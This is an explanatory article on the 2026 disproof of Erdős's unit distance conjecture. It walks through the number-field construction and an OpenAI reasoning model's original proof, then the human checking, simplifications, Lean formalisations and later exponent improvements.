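Starting from 1 and 5, this gives at least 19 words of two letters, then 65, then 211, and in general at least 3^(n+1) − 2^(n+1) words of n letters. This bound is always positive, but in a finite group of this kind all sufficiently long words equal 0, so the group must be infinite. With seven relations, the bound rises to 1,265 at seven letters but is negative at nine, so it no longer rules out a finite group.

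Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna's *Cutting towers of number fields* (2019) uses a version of the theorem that also covers longer relations. If a group with five generators and six relations were finite, the polynomial 1 − 5t + 6t² would be positive for every t between 0 and 1. At t = 0.4 it equals −0.04, so such a group must be infinite.

### Forcing 101 to split

The proof needs more than an infinite tower, because a prime that splits in the first few fields may stop splitting higher up. The Galois group can be used to prevent this, because it contains a Frobenius element for every prime p that does not ramify. This element is a symmetry that has the same effect as raising to the p-th power, up to multiples of a prime factor of p. The prime splits completely exactly when its Frobenius element leaves every number in the field unchanged.

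For example, (√5)³ = 5√5 differs from −√5 by 6√5, a multiple of 3, so the Frobenius element of 3 changes the sign of √5, and 3 does not split in Q(√5). But (√5)¹¹ = 3125√5 differs from √5 by 3124√5, a multiple of 11, so the Frobenius element of 11 leaves √5 unchanged, and 11 splits as (4 + √5)(4 − √5).

To force a prime to split, one adds the relation that its Frobenius element equals 1. This replaces G by a smaller group, the Galois group of the part of the tower where the prime splits completely. Different prime factors of p can have different Frobenius elements, but setting one of them equal to 1 makes the others equal 1 too, so one relation is enough.

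Two fields of degree 4 show the effect. An odd prime p that does not divide m splits in Q(√m) exactly when some square leaves the same remainder as m on division by p, and a similar test works for quadratic extensions of Q(√m). Modulo 101, 44² equals 17, so √17 corresponds to 44 or −44, and 17 + 4√17 corresponds to 92 or 43. These are the squares of 30 and 12, so 101 splits completely in the field generated by √(17 + 4√17). The same calculation for the field generated by √(65 + 8√65), where only 5 and 13 ramify, gives 40 and 90, neither of which is a square modulo 101. In that field 101 has two prime factors instead of four, so the new relation removes the field from the tower.

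Alon and colleagues chose 101 because it already splits in the field of degree 32. The following squares show this:

- 45² = 5 + 20 × 101
- 35² = 13 + 12 × 101
- 44² = 17 + 19 × 101
- 18² = 21 + 3 × 101
- 29² = 33 + 8 × 101

Also, 101 = (10 + i)(10 − i), so it still splits completely once i is added. It is the smallest prime that meets all these conditions.

Because 101 splits in the field of degree 32, setting its Frobenius element equal to 1 adds a relation without removing a generator. The new group therefore has five generators and at most 5 + 1 = 6 relations. Since 6 is less than 5²/4 = 6.25, the group is infinite, and the tower never ends even though 101 must split in every field. If 101 did not split in the field of degree 32, its Frobenius element would change the sign of at least one of the five square roots. Setting it equal to 1 would then remove a generator and leave four generators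 with up to five relations. The theorem would not apply, because 5 is greater than 4²/4 = 4.

If only the primes 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 ramified, there would be four generators and at most four relations. The tower would still be infinite, but this count would leave no room to force a prime to split. Six ramified primes leave room for one split prime, seven leave room for three, and eleven leave room for 15. OpenAI's original proof, which uses fields whose degrees are powers of 3, relies on the same quadratic growth to make many primes split at once.

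The theorem does not produce polynomials for the fields. It proves that they exist, which is all the disproof needs.

### The whole proof with numbers

Let r = 510,510 be the bound on the root discriminant. The disproof now consists of the following steps:

1. Choose a field L of degree f from the tower and let K = L(i). In K, 101 has 2f different prime ideal factors, which form f mirror pairs.
2. Choose k factors from each pair, with repetition allowed. This can be done in (k + 1)^f ways, and the class number of K is at most r^(2f). At least ((k + 1)/r²)^f choices therefore fall into the same ideal class.
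3. Turn these choices into different numbers that have absolute value 1 in every embedding. Their common denominator is 101^(2k), which doesn't depend on f.
4. Divide the integers of K by 101^(2k) to get a lattice in f complex dimensions that contains all these numbers. In the notation of the geometric half, u is (k + 1)/r², v is r/2 = 255,255 and δ is 101^(−2k).
5. Choose k so that u is greater than 36v/π, which means that k + 1 must be greater than 18r³/π.
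6. Take the lattice points in a suitably shifted window of radius 2 and keep one coordinate of each. This gives a set of points in the plane whose number of unit distances exceeds the number of points by a factor that grows exponentially with f.
7. Repeat this for fields of higher and higher degree. Since r, k and δ stay the same, the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount, which disproves the conjecture.

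Alon and colleagues choose the smallest k that meets the condition in step 5. The value of 18r³/π is about 762,316,628,416,213,961.33, so k + 1 is the next whole number, ending in 962. The exponent is then

1 + log(uπ/(36v))/log(36/δ²) ≈ 1 + 6.24 × 10^−38.

### Why the exponent is so close to 1

The fraction's numerator is tiny because k + 1 exceeds the required value by only 0.67 out of 7.6 × 10^17. So uπ/(36v) is about 1 + 8.8 × 10^−19, and its logarithm is about 8.8 × 10^−19. The fraction's denominator is huge because the common denominator 101^(2k) has about 3 × 10^18 digits, which makes the logarithm of 36/δ² about 1.4 × 10^19. Dividing the first logarithm by the second gives 6.24 × 10^−38.

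The small numerator is easy to avoid. With the same fields and estimates, making k about 2.7 times as large raises the numerator to 1, while the denominator grows only by the same factor. The exponent is then about 1 + 2.6 × 10^−20. Alon and colleagues wanted a short proof, for which any exponent above 1 was enough.

The size of k is harder to reduce, since it has to grow with the cube of r. The bound of 255,255 on the root discriminant of L is generous. Hajir and colleagues constructed an infinite tower of fields with only real embeddings whose root discriminants stay below 857.57. If one could also make a suitable prime split in such a tower, k would only have to be about 3 × 10^10. If the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, however, root discriminants cannot stay below about 215 in an infinite tower of such fields.

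With the original choice of k, the proof gives no useful bound for point sets of any practical size. It guarantees an average of about (1 + 8.8 × 10^−19)^f partners per point. This average reaches 2 only when f is about 8 × 10^17, though evenly spaced points on a line already average almost 2. For this f, the upper bound on the number of points has about 5 × 10^36 digits.

### Earlier uses of the same towers

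Hajir and colleagues had already proved that infinitely many primes can split completely in an infinite tower of number fields with bounded root discriminants, which answered a question of Yasutaka Ihara. Their method depends on the depth of a group element, which measures how far it is from being a generator. A generator has depth 1, its square has depth at least 2, and its fourth power has depth at least 4. A relation of depth m adds t^m to the polynomial in their test, so deep relations change the polynomial very little.

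The tower with six ramified primes shows how this works. Before any prime is forced to split, its polynomial can be taken as 1 − 5t + 5t², which equals −0.25 at t = 1/2. Now choose infinitely many primes whose Frobenius elements have depth at least 4, 5, 6 and so on. Chebotarev's density theorem, which describes how often each possible Frobenius element occurs, guarantees that such primes exist. Forcing all of them to split adds at most

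1/16 + 1/32 + 1/64 + … = 1/8

to the polynomial at t = 1/2. The total is still negative, so the tower is still infinite. Under the generalised Riemann hypothesis, though, these primes must be rare. At most a constant times √X log X primes up to X can split completely in such a tower, while there are about X/log X primes in all.

Coding theorists had used such towers since the 1980s. An error-correcting code is a collection of words of equal length, any two of which differ in many places, so that a reader can recover a word even if some of its symbols are wrong. One way to construct a code is to write down the remainders of whole numbers modulo several primes. For example, each number from 0 to 14 gives a four-symbol word, made up of its remainders modulo 3, 5, 7 and 11. If two different numbers had the same remainders for two of these primes, their difference would be divisible by the product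 of those primes, which is at least 15. This is impossible because the numbers differ by at most 14. Any two words therefore differ in at least three of the four places.

Lenstra pointed out in *Codes from algebraic number fields* (1986) that this method gives only finitely many codes if the number of symbols is bounded, because there are only finitely many small primes. He replaced the whole numbers with the integers of a number field and the primes with prime ideals. A small prime that splits completely in a field of high degree gives many prime ideals, each with as few remainders as the prime itself, so the code can have long words with a small set of symbols.

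As in the disproof, the field's discriminant Δ causes a loss. *The q-ary Gilbert-Varshamov bound can be improved for all but finitely many* (2024), by Xue-Bin Liang, gives the formula for a version of Lenstra's codes. A code that uses N prime ideals, each with at least b remainders, has at least b^G/√|Δ| words, and any two words differ in at least N + 1 − G places. Here G is a whole number no larger than N, and b^G must be at least √|Δ|. Unless the root discriminant stays bounded, √|Δ| eventually outgrows b^G.

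Guruswami (2001) used both properties the disproof needs. He showed that a simpler kind of number field code can be good at arbitrarily large lengths with an alphabet of as few as 19 symbols. His proof relies on infinite class field towers in which some primes of small norm split completely.

In 1987 Simon Litsyn and Michael Tsfasman used class field towers to pack equal balls in high-dimensional spaces, with the centres of the balls at the points of a lattice. If the lattice comes from a field with bounded root discriminant, the share of space that the balls fill falls by at most a constant factor with each added dimension. With a cubic grid, it falls faster than any such rate. Tsfasman's *Global fields, codes and sphere packings* later described eight constructions of good codes and packings, some from number fields and others from the related function fields.

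Alon and colleagues do not regard the tower as the new part of the disproof. They also note that codes and sphere packings are already high-dimensional problems, so a lattice in many dimensions is a natural choice there. It is less obvious for points in the plane.

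## How the model produced the proof and how it was checked and simplified

Mathematicians wrote the shorter proof, which uses 101 and six ramified primes, after reading the proof from OpenAI's model. The model had proved the same theorem using fields whose degrees are powers of 3.

### A test on Erdős problems

In early May 2026, researchers at OpenAI tested unreleased models on a selection of Erdős problems. According to Sawin, Lijie Chen used the model that solved the unit distance problem. Chen and two colleagues, Alexander Wei and Hongxun Wu, gave a slightly different account in the OpenAI Podcast episode *How a reasoning model cracked an 80-year-old math problem*. They said that two people, one of them Wu, had submitted the problem to two different internal models, and both got correct solutions.

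OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. The model had the tools of an ordinary ChatGPT session, so it could run code and search the web. Chen recalled that it began by looking up the word "unit" in the Cambridge Dictionary. OpenAI calls the result autonomous in the sense that nobody guided the model, though it did have access to published mathematics.

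An AI system also wrote the prompt, which OpenAI published in full. The task was to prove or disprove the sharper form of Erdős's conjecture, that U(n) is at most n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C. The prompt doesn't indicate which answer experts expected, and it rules out partial results, such as an upper bound with an exponent slightly below 4/3. Disproving this form only requires showing that no constant C works. The model proved a stronger result, a lower bound with a fixed exponent above 1, which also refutes the weaker bound n^(1+o(1)).

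According to Alon and colleagues, the model produced the mathematics "in one shot", and people then improved the exposition with help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. "One shot" means that a single prompt led to a complete answer, but it leaves open how many times OpenAI had tried.

OpenAI did not name the model in its announcement or its paper. It also didn't say how much the run cost, how many attempts were made or how many other Erdős problems were in the test. Afterwards, it measured how often its models solve this problem with different amounts of computation. In the OpenAI Podcast episode, the team put the success rate at almost 50% when the model has a lot of time to think. The first solution was therefore probably not a fluke, but we don't know how many of the other problems the model failed to solve.

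OpenAI disclosed more about a later set of results. On 1 August, Willison (2026) reported in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the company had named the model behind ten new proofs, an internal version of Astra. OpenAI said each proof cost less than $2,000 at the token prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison noted that OpenAI still hadn't said how many problems it had spent that much on without finding a solution. OpenAI has not published comparable figures for the unit distance proof.

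### The 125 pages of reasoning

The model's final answer is about three pages long. OpenAI reprinted it word for word in a paper of about 18 pages, which is the paper Sawin was referring to when he wrote that his own was essentially the same length. Some accounts say that the proof is 125 pages long, but that is the length of OpenAI's summary of the model's chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes while it works towards an answer.

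OpenAI calls the summary "rewritten", and Scientific American reports that outside experts saw only an edited version of the reasoning. The summary shows which ideas the model tried, but it is poor evidence of how long the model spent on each one or how many dead ends it hit.

The first five pages go through known bounds and simple constructions. One construction takes the sums of all subsets of d unit vectors in unrelated directions. This gives n = 2^d points and (n/2) log₂ n unit distances, which is fewer than Erdős's grid has for large n. The model then tries the m-th roots of unity, which are m equally spaced points on the unit circle. All m roots are integer combinations of just φ(m) of them, where φ(m) counts the whole numbers up to m that share no factor with m other than 1. But m is at most about log log m times φ(m), so this improves on the subset sums by a factor of only about log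 log log n.

Another attempt used finite fields, where coordinates are remainders modulo a prime and n points can have about n^(4/3) pairs at distance 1. If the same network of points and unit distances exists modulo arbitrarily large primes, it also exists with complex coordinates. But these coordinates need not be real, so the network may not exist in the ordinary plane.

The turn to number fields comes on page 6. Each unit distance between two points in the plane gives a polynomial equation, (x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² = 1. If a system of these equations has a real solution with distinct points, it also has one in which every coordinate is the root of a polynomial with rational coefficients. The search can therefore be limited to points with coordinates in number fields without lowering the maximum number of unit distances. The corners of a unit equilateral triangle, for example, need only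 rational numbers and √3. For larger sets, the degree of the field might have to be very large, perhaps exponential in the number of points n.

The model first treated this as an obstacle, because it saw no way to get a useful bound from fields of such high degree. In the next paragraph, it suggested that the degree might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". On the same page, it already mentions quotients of numbers by their mirror images, CM fields and a window that bounds every embedding at once. It also raises the main difficulty, which is that a large discriminant might cancel the gain from the many choices offered by a prime that splits into many factors.

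Arul Shankar, who read the summary, writes in the companion paper that most of it is about building a counterexample, although experts believed the conjecture was true. The model moved quickly from one idea to the next until a paragraph that begins "Suppose optimistically that", then worked methodically towards the proof.

Near the end, the model tested its construction against known theorems. Kronecker's theorem doesn't rule the construction out, because it applies only to algebraic integers and the numbers in the construction have denominators. As a small example, the model gave the roots of 2x² + 3x + 2, which are (−3 ± √−7)/4. Both have absolute value 1, but neither is a root of unity.

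### The model's argument with powers of 3

By page 118 the model had a complete argument that used towers built on powers of 2 over a real quadratic field. On page 119 it replaced 2 with 3. Alon and colleagues say the reason is unclear, apart from a remark in the summary about "nuisances" in 2-towers, but the summary names specific complications. The main one is that a field in a tower built on powers of 2 can have complex embeddings even if the field below it has only real ones, because complex conjugation is a symmetry of order 2. A group whose size is a power of 3 contains no element of order 2, so all embeddings in a tower built on powers of 3 automatically stay real.

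The model's construction begins with ℓ primes that leave remainder 1 on division by 3, such as 7, 13, 19 and 31. Each prime has a corresponding field of degree 3 that has only real embeddings and in which no other prime ramifies. For 7, this field is generated by 2cos(2π/7), a root of x³ + x² − 2x − 1. Together the ℓ fields generate a field M of degree 3^ℓ. M contains another field F of degree 3, in which all ℓ primes ramify.

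M adds no ramification over F. Each of the ℓ primes has e = 3 in both fields, so a prime r contributes r^(2/3) to both root discriminants. For example, if the primes are 7 and 13, F has degree 3 and M has degree 9, and both have root discriminant 91^(2/3), or about 20.2. The model used the tower of all fields above F that add no ramification and whose degree over F is a power of 3. Every field in this tower has the same root discriminant as F.

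The symmetries of M that leave F unchanged form a group with ℓ − 1 generators, so the Galois group of the whole tower needs some number d ≥ ℓ − 1 of generators. By Shafarevich's bound for fields like F, the Galois group has at most d + 2 relations.

Forcing a prime to split requires more relations here than in the simplified proof. The prime already has three different factors in F, and their Frobenius elements may be unrelated, so the model had to set all three equal to 1. Forcing t primes to split therefore gives at most d + 2 + 3t relations. The tower is infinite by the Golod–Shafarevich theorem if this number is at most d²/4, so t can be almost d²/12.

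The model used each prime factor at most once. In a field of degree f in the tower, t split primes have tf mirror pairs of factors once i is added, which gives 2^(tf) choices. These must outnumber the ideal classes. Alon and colleagues bound the class number using the discriminant, which shows it is at most 2^(cf), where c depends only on the ramified primes. The table compares t with c for the smallest suitable ramified primes, counting only the ℓ − 1 generators that M guarantees.

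| Ramified primes ℓ | Split primes t | Class number exponent c |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 70 |
| 50 | 183 | 505 |
| 100 | 783 | 1,159 |
| 200 | 3,233 | 2,620 |

With these estimates, t overtakes c at around 160 ramified primes. The model set t to about d²/100, well below the limit, and compared rates of growth instead of calculating such a value. The number of split primes then grows at least like ℓ², while c grows only like ℓ log ℓ, so t exceeds c once ℓ is large enough.

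The split primes in this argument are also huge. They must already split in M, so that the number of generators stays unchanged, and in Q(i), so that their factors form mirror pairs once i is added. M and Q(i) together generate a field of degree 2 × 3^ℓ, so for ℓ = 200 at most about one prime in 5 × 10^95 meets both conditions. Chebotarev's theorem guarantees that enough of them exist, and the disproof doesn't depend on their size.

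### Simplifications by Wang and Sawin

Victor Wang suggested going back to towers built on powers of 2, according to a footnote in Sawin's paper. In the companion paper, the tower starts from the rational numbers instead of a field of degree 3, so each split prime needs one relation instead of three. The first fields come from ordinary square roots, so a reader can check by hand that 101 splits in them. Alon and colleagues handle the problem of real embeddings by allowing only fields whose embeddings are all real, a case that a textbook bound on the number of relations already covers.

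After reading the model's proof, Will Sawin suggested a larger change to the argument. In that proof, each mirror pair gives only two choices, so more choices require more split primes. More split primes require more relations, which require more generators and therefore more ramified primes. The added ramified primes raise the root discriminant and with it the bound on the class number. The proof works only because the number of split primes eventually grows faster than this bound.

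Sawin suggested using a single split prime and taking its factors up to k times, as the simplified proof does. Increasing k gives more choices without changing the fields, so one can fix the tower first and then make k as large as needed. This avoids comparing ℓ² with ℓ log ℓ.

Alon and colleagues call the model's argument "unnecessarily subtle" for a related reason. The number of split primes need not depend on the number of ramified primes, because Hajir and colleagues had already used Frobenius elements of increasing depth to make infinitely many primes split in an infinite tower. The model only required its Frobenius elements to have depth at least 2, which preserves the number of generators but allows only a limited number of split primes.

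With both simplifications, the full proof takes about four pages.

### The October 2025 episode and the human checks

Seven months earlier, in October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on 11 others. GPT-5 had actually found solutions that other people had already published. Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, quoting TechCrunch, reports that Yann LeCun and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis taunted OpenAI over the mistake.

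The October proofs may have been correct, but they were wrongly called new, so a careful announcement in May had to establish novelty as well as correctness. OpenAI consulted outside mathematicians before announcing the unit distance result and published their companion paper on the same day. Thomas Bloom, whose website catalogues Erdős's problems, was one of its authors. Novelty was also easier to judge this time. Alon thinks that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had considered the problem, so an earlier disproof would very likely have been noticed.

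OpenAI first sent the model's answer to an AI grading system, which reported high confidence that it was correct. People examined it closely only after that. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, two mathematicians at OpenAI, did not believe it at first. One of the podcast guests recalled that Sawhney called the proof definitely wrong, probably after looking at it for five or ten minutes, and later gave it a 50% chance of being right. He and Sellke became more convinced after looking for a mistake for about a day without finding one.

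They then asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew the theory of infinite class field towers. Litt writes in the companion paper that he was soon convinced. Victor Wang adds that the check went smoothly because the argument fits on a few pages and requires only one or two semesters of graduate number theory. He thinks people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer proof.

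The simplified proof is better evidence that the theorem is correct than the nine signatures on the companion paper. To simplify the proof, the mathematicians had to rebuild the argument with different fields and a different use of split primes, so the theorem no longer depends on the details of the model's answer. The signatures are not all independent checks, since Gowers says in the paper that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail. His signature therefore adds little to the number theorists' judgement of its correctness.

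They also found prior work that the model had not credited. Its answer names Golod, Shafarevich, Chebotarev and Minkowski but cites no papers. Melanie Matchett Wood objects in the companion paper that the AI proof did not properly reference closely related ideas in the literature. OpenAI's published version, to which people added references, describes the construction of the fields as a special case of a method by Hajir and Maire.

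### Formal proofs in Lean

Lean checks every step of a proof mechanically, but someone must first write the proof in Lean's language. Two groups used AI systems to do this for the proof in OpenAI's paper. Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues present a formalisation of 14,831 lines in *Beyond the Library* (2026). The AI company Logical Intelligence describes its own, which has 33,087 lines, in *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026), published on 28 May.

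Both take two published theorems as given, the Golod–Shafarevich theorem and Shafarevich's bound on the number of relations.

Soltani Moakhar and colleagues defend such assumptions in general. They want a formalisation to cover what a paper itself proves and to treat results from earlier papers as axioms, much as a referee does not recheck the proof of every cited theorem. Logical Intelligence began with around 30 unproved results and reduced them to these two.

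Assumptions of this kind are a weak point because anything can be proved from a false assumption, and Lean would accept the proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London found errors in how Logical Intelligence's first version stated the outside theorems. The company's AI system corrected the errors in a second version.

A weaker result got a complete Lean proof first. Reservoir's *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*, a page in Lean's package index, describes a formalisation from 11 June of L. Alpöge's one-page proof that, for every constant C, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with more than n^(1 + C/log log n) unit distances. The proof does not give a fixed exponent above 1, but it would have fully answered the prompt that OpenAI gave its model. It needs no class field towers, and the formalisation assumes nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms.

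On 26 June, Boris Alexeev announced a Lean proof that closed the gap in the formal proof of the full theorem. It assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics, according to Buzzard's Xena Project blog post *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*. Alexeev, who works at OpenAI, had earlier helped find the exact maximum number of unit distances for up to 21 points. He produced the Lean proof by guiding the company's model Sol.

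The difficult part was the number theory behind Shafarevich's bound. It depends on global class field theory, which describes the extensions of a number field that have commutative groups of symmetries. Buzzard says the number theory used in the disproof takes more than 100 pages to prove. He writes that formalising the global theory had seemed like a fantasy in 2025. Sol wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks, while Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, has 2.3 million lines and took nine years to write.

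Buzzard ran the code on his own machine, in a sandbox because Lean programs can run arbitrary commands, and confirmed that it proves hard theorems of global class field theory. The public repository, *Erdos90* by plby, contains the model's original Lean proof and essentially the version submitted to lean-eval, a collection of formal challenge problems. Kim Morrison had submitted the formal statement of the theorem to that collection, where it was still listed as unsolved in June. A reader has to check only a few lines to confirm that the statement matches Erdős's problem, since Lean checks the rest.

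## How large the exponent is

The model's original proof gives no value for the exponent, and the short proof gives about 1 + 6 × 10^−38. When OpenAI announced the disproof, Will Sawin already had a much larger value. Sawin proved that, for arbitrarily large n, some sets of n points have at least a constant times n^1.014114 unit distances. The exponent in the upper bound, 4/3, exceeds 1 by about 24 times as much as Sawin's does.

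In both proofs, the excess is the logarithm of the number of partners per point divided by the logarithm of the number of points. Both logarithms are proportional to f, the degree of the real field L. The exponent rises if each point has more partners or if there are fewer points. Sawin improved nearly every part of the proof in one of these two ways.

### Primes that do not split completely

The short proof uses only the prime 101, because smaller primes do not split completely in its first fields. Sawin allows a prime to have half as many factors, so even 2 and 3 are usable.

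The number 3 stays prime in Q(i) and in Q(√5), so it cannot split completely in Q(i, √5). But it does factor there into one mirror pair,

3 = (φ + i/φ)(φ − i/φ), where φ = (1 + √5)/2.

Dividing the first factor by the second gives (√5 + 2i)/3, which has absolute value 1 in every embedding. A prime that splits completely in this field has two mirror pairs, so it offers more choices than 3 does. But the factors of 3 have norm 9, while those of 101 have norm 101, and smaller norms lead to fewer points.

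This also makes it easier to show that the tower is infinite. The short proof adds the relation that the Frobenius element of 101 equals 1, while Sawin requires only that the square of a Frobenius element equals 1. A square cannot belong to a smallest set of generators, so the new relation cannot remove a generator, and the prime doesn't have to split in the first fields of the tower. This helps when there are many ramified primes, because few primes then split completely in the first field. If that field contains 13 independent square roots, only about one prime in 8,192 does.

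### A sparser lattice

The short proof makes its lattice much finer than necessary. It divides each product of prime ideals by a fixed product, then divides the resulting number by its mirror image, which leads to the common denominator p^(2k).

Sawin looks for many numbers β in the CM field whose product with their complex conjugate is the same number α in L. In each embedding, all these β lie on a circle of radius √α, so dividing that coordinate by √α puts them on the unit circle. Erdős did the same with 4 + 7i and 8 + i, which both lie at distance √65 from the origin. Sawin's lattice is an ideal that contains all the β, rather than the whole ring of integers divided by a large number.

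Suppose a prime p splits completely and the construction uses up to k copies of each factor. In the short proof, p then contributes p^(4kf) to the upper bound on the number of points. In Sawin's version it contributes only p^(kf), with the same number of choices. Since the prime powers make up nearly all of this bound, this change alone roughly quadruples the exponent's excess over 1.

The difficulty is that two products in the same ideal class may give numbers β for which ββ′ differs by a unit. If that unit is the square of another unit of L, dividing β by the other unit removes the difference. For example, if the unit is (3 + √5)/2, which equals φ², one can divide β by φ. Up to square factors, L has only 2^f units, and Sawin sorts the products by unit as well as by ideal class.

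### Fewer classes

Multiplying each product of prime ideals by its mirror image gives the same ideal of L for every product. The ratio of any two products can therefore lie in only some of the ideal classes of the CM field. The number of these classes is at most twice the relative class number, which is the class number of the CM field divided by that of L.

Sawin bounds the relative class number with a theorem by Stéphane Louboutin. The fields in his final calculation have root discriminant 1.6 × 10^8. The bound in the short proof allows (2.6 × 10^16)^f classes for these fields, while Louboutin's theorem allows about 52,000^f, up to a constant factor. Sorting by units as well doubles the base to about 104,000.

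### Starting from a quadratic field

In the short proof, the six primes from 3 to 17 can ramify further as the tower rises, so the bound on the root discriminant is 510,510. Sawin starts with the quadratic field Q(√m), where m is the product of the ramified primes, and allows no further ramification above it. Every field in his tower then has root discriminant √(4m), which is about 1,010 for the same six primes. If an odd number of the ramified primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4, adding i to these fields does not increase their root discriminant.

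In exchange, the Galois group may need two more relations than generators, whereas the group in the short proof needs no more relations than generators. With six ramified primes, there could be five generators and seven relations, which is too many relations for the Golod–Shafarevich theorem to apply, even before any prime is forced to split. Sawin therefore uses more ramified primes.

### The final calculation

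Sawin takes the 13 odd primes from 3 to 43 as the ramified primes. The group has at least 12 generators. If it has exactly 12, there are at most 14 relations at first, and he adds 22 more to control the factors of 22 chosen primes. The total is then at most 36, which equals 12²/4, the most relations that the condition for an infinite group allows. The condition would be easier to meet with more than 12 generators.

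The chosen primes are the 10 primes from 2 to 29, which ramify in the starting field, and 12 primes between 47 and 179 that stay prime in it. Each of these primes adds one relation. A prime that splits in the starting field would add two relations, because its two factors have separate Frobenius elements.

Each prime also has its own power k, from 50 for the prime 2 down to 6 for the largest primes. Each increase of k by one adds one choice per mirror pair but multiplies the number of points by the same factor. For the prime 2, raising k from 49 to 50 still increases the exponent slightly, but raising it to 51 would lower the exponent.

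The table gives the base of each quantity's exponential growth, ignoring constant factors. With f = 2, for example, one would square the entries.

| Quantity | Growth for each unit of f |
|---|---|
| Ways to choose prime factors | 2.5 × 10^8 |
| Classes, including the sorting by units | 104,000 |
| Unit steps in the largest class, at least | 2,420 |
| Partners per point in a window of radius 72, at least | 2,355 |
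| Points in the window, at most | 8 × 10^238 |

Sawin divides the logarithms by 2f, the number of real dimensions, instead of f. This gives a numerator of 3.8822 and a denominator of 275.055, so the ratio is 0.014114. The window's radius contributes only about 5 of the 275 in the denominator, and the powers of the chosen primes contribute the rest. The exponent is therefore small mainly because the construction needs so many prime factors to outnumber the classes.

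### Improvements since May

Sawin suggested three ways to improve his bound: choosing better primes and powers, proving sharper bounds on class numbers, and finding towers that satisfy different conditions. The choice of primes was the easiest to improve. On 21 May, *Improving the lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) gave an exponent of 1.03172, found with GPT-5.5 Pro.

Most of this gain comes from using more ramified primes. The number of relations one can add grows like the square of the number of ramified primes: 13 ramified primes allow 22 relations, and 74 allow 1,257. The logarithm of the root discriminant grows more slowly, so there are more choices of prime factors relative to the number of classes. But the added primes keep getting larger, which increases the number of points, so adding more eventually stops helping.

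In *Optimizing explicit unit-distance lower-bound certificates*, Emmerich (2026) kept Sawin's 13 ramified primes and measured how much one can gain from better chosen primes, powers and window sizes. A simple search that ranked primes by their value per relation replaced eight of the ten primes that ramify in the starting field, keeping only 2 and 3. Primes that ramify in the starting field have half as many factors in L as those that stay prime there, so they offer fewer choices for the same relation. Emmerich then used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly combines and randomly changes the best candidates. It reached an exponent of 1.01526 after 23,064 trials, which took less than ten minutes on an ordinary computer. Emmerich and Cordella later applied the same program to 67 ramified primes and obtained 1.031.

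The largest exponents come from a discussion on the question-and-answer site MathOverflow, "What is the unit distance exponent?" The table combines values from *Erdős unit distance exponent* with those reported elsewhere. In it, mlewko and spiderduckpig are usernames.

| Date in 2026 | Exponent | Found by | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May | 1.03184 | mlewko | 74 ramified and 1,082 chosen primes, found with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
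| 22 May | 1.03190 | spiderduckpig | A few different ramified primes |
| 22 May | 1.03335 | spiderduckpig | A finer version of the Golod–Shafarevich test |
| 22 May | 1.03447 | Naslund | Better estimates for classes and for the window |
| 24 May | 1.03467 | Naslund | Full use of the new estimates, with 48 ramified primes |
| 25 May | 1.03583 | Naslund | A better count of the points, with 39 ramified primes |
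| June | above 1.036 | MathOverflow discussion, as reported by Emmerich | Further updates |

The values up to 1.03190 come only from putting different numbers into Sawin's formula, so a short program can check them. Emmerich's program checks his values and Sawin's, but he did not run it on the values from MathOverflow. The values from 1.03335 on depend on changes to the proof, so checking them requires reading the new arguments.

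Naslund, working with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, used the finer test from spiderduckpig's answer, a sharper bound on the number of classes and a more exact calculation of how many points stay in the window after a unit step. The improvement of 25 May concerns the number of points, which Sawin bounds by drawing non-overlapping balls around them. He notes that this bound is much larger than the average. For his fields, it is too large by a factor of about 10^8 for each unit of f. Naslund replaced it with an estimate based on the volume of space per lattice point.

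On 4 July, *A digestion of unit distance constructions* still gave 1.03583 as the best exponent and did not include the June values that Emmerich mentions. In October, OpenAI released a large collection of new results, described in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The index, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), lists one group of papers as "Planar distinct distances and unit-distance bounds", which does not indicate whether the unit-distance bounds are upper or lower. As of December 2026, the largest explicit exponent reported is just above 1.036, but the October papers may have narrowed the gap between that value and 4/3.

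### The ceiling of 1.243

At Thomas Bloom's suggestion, Sawin examined how far the method could go. He kept his two lemmas for counting points and unit steps, but allowed any sequence of fields, chosen primes and powers. He then assumed the best case imaginable, in which the relative class number is 1 and every prime splits completely.

Even then, using more primes eventually stops helping, because each prime factor adds to the number of points. The best choice uses the factors of 2 up to five times, those of 3 up to three times, those of 5 up to twice, and those of 7, 11, 13 and 17 once. It leaves out larger primes because the points they add outweigh their contribution. The fraction in Sawin's theorem, 3.88/275, becomes about 2.96/12.19, and he proves that the exponent can't exceed 1 + 1/4.116, or about 1.243.

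No one knows of any fields that come close to this ideal case, and there may be none. When many small primes split in a field, their products tend to fall into many different classes, which makes the class number large. A proof that the relative class number must be large in such fields would lower the ceiling. Sawin suggests that the method of Ellenberg and Venkatesh might give such a proof. Another approach uses L-functions, which encode how primes factor in a field, but Siegel zeros complicate it. These are hypothetical exceptions to the generalised Riemann hypothesis that could make a class number unusually small.

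The ceiling could also rise, because it applies only to the two lemmas as Sawin wrote them. Naslund has since changed both, so the ceiling for his version has to be calculated separately. A construction that produces unit steps without sorting products into classes might avoid the ceiling. The only known upper bound that applies to every arrangement of points is the much older n^(4/3).

### Which values of n

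The original theorem and Sawin's improvement hold for infinitely many n, but not for every n. Sawin finds a suitable field for every degree that is a sufficiently large power of 2. Each successive field has twice the degree and squares the limit on the number of points, so the guaranteed set sizes may be very far apart.

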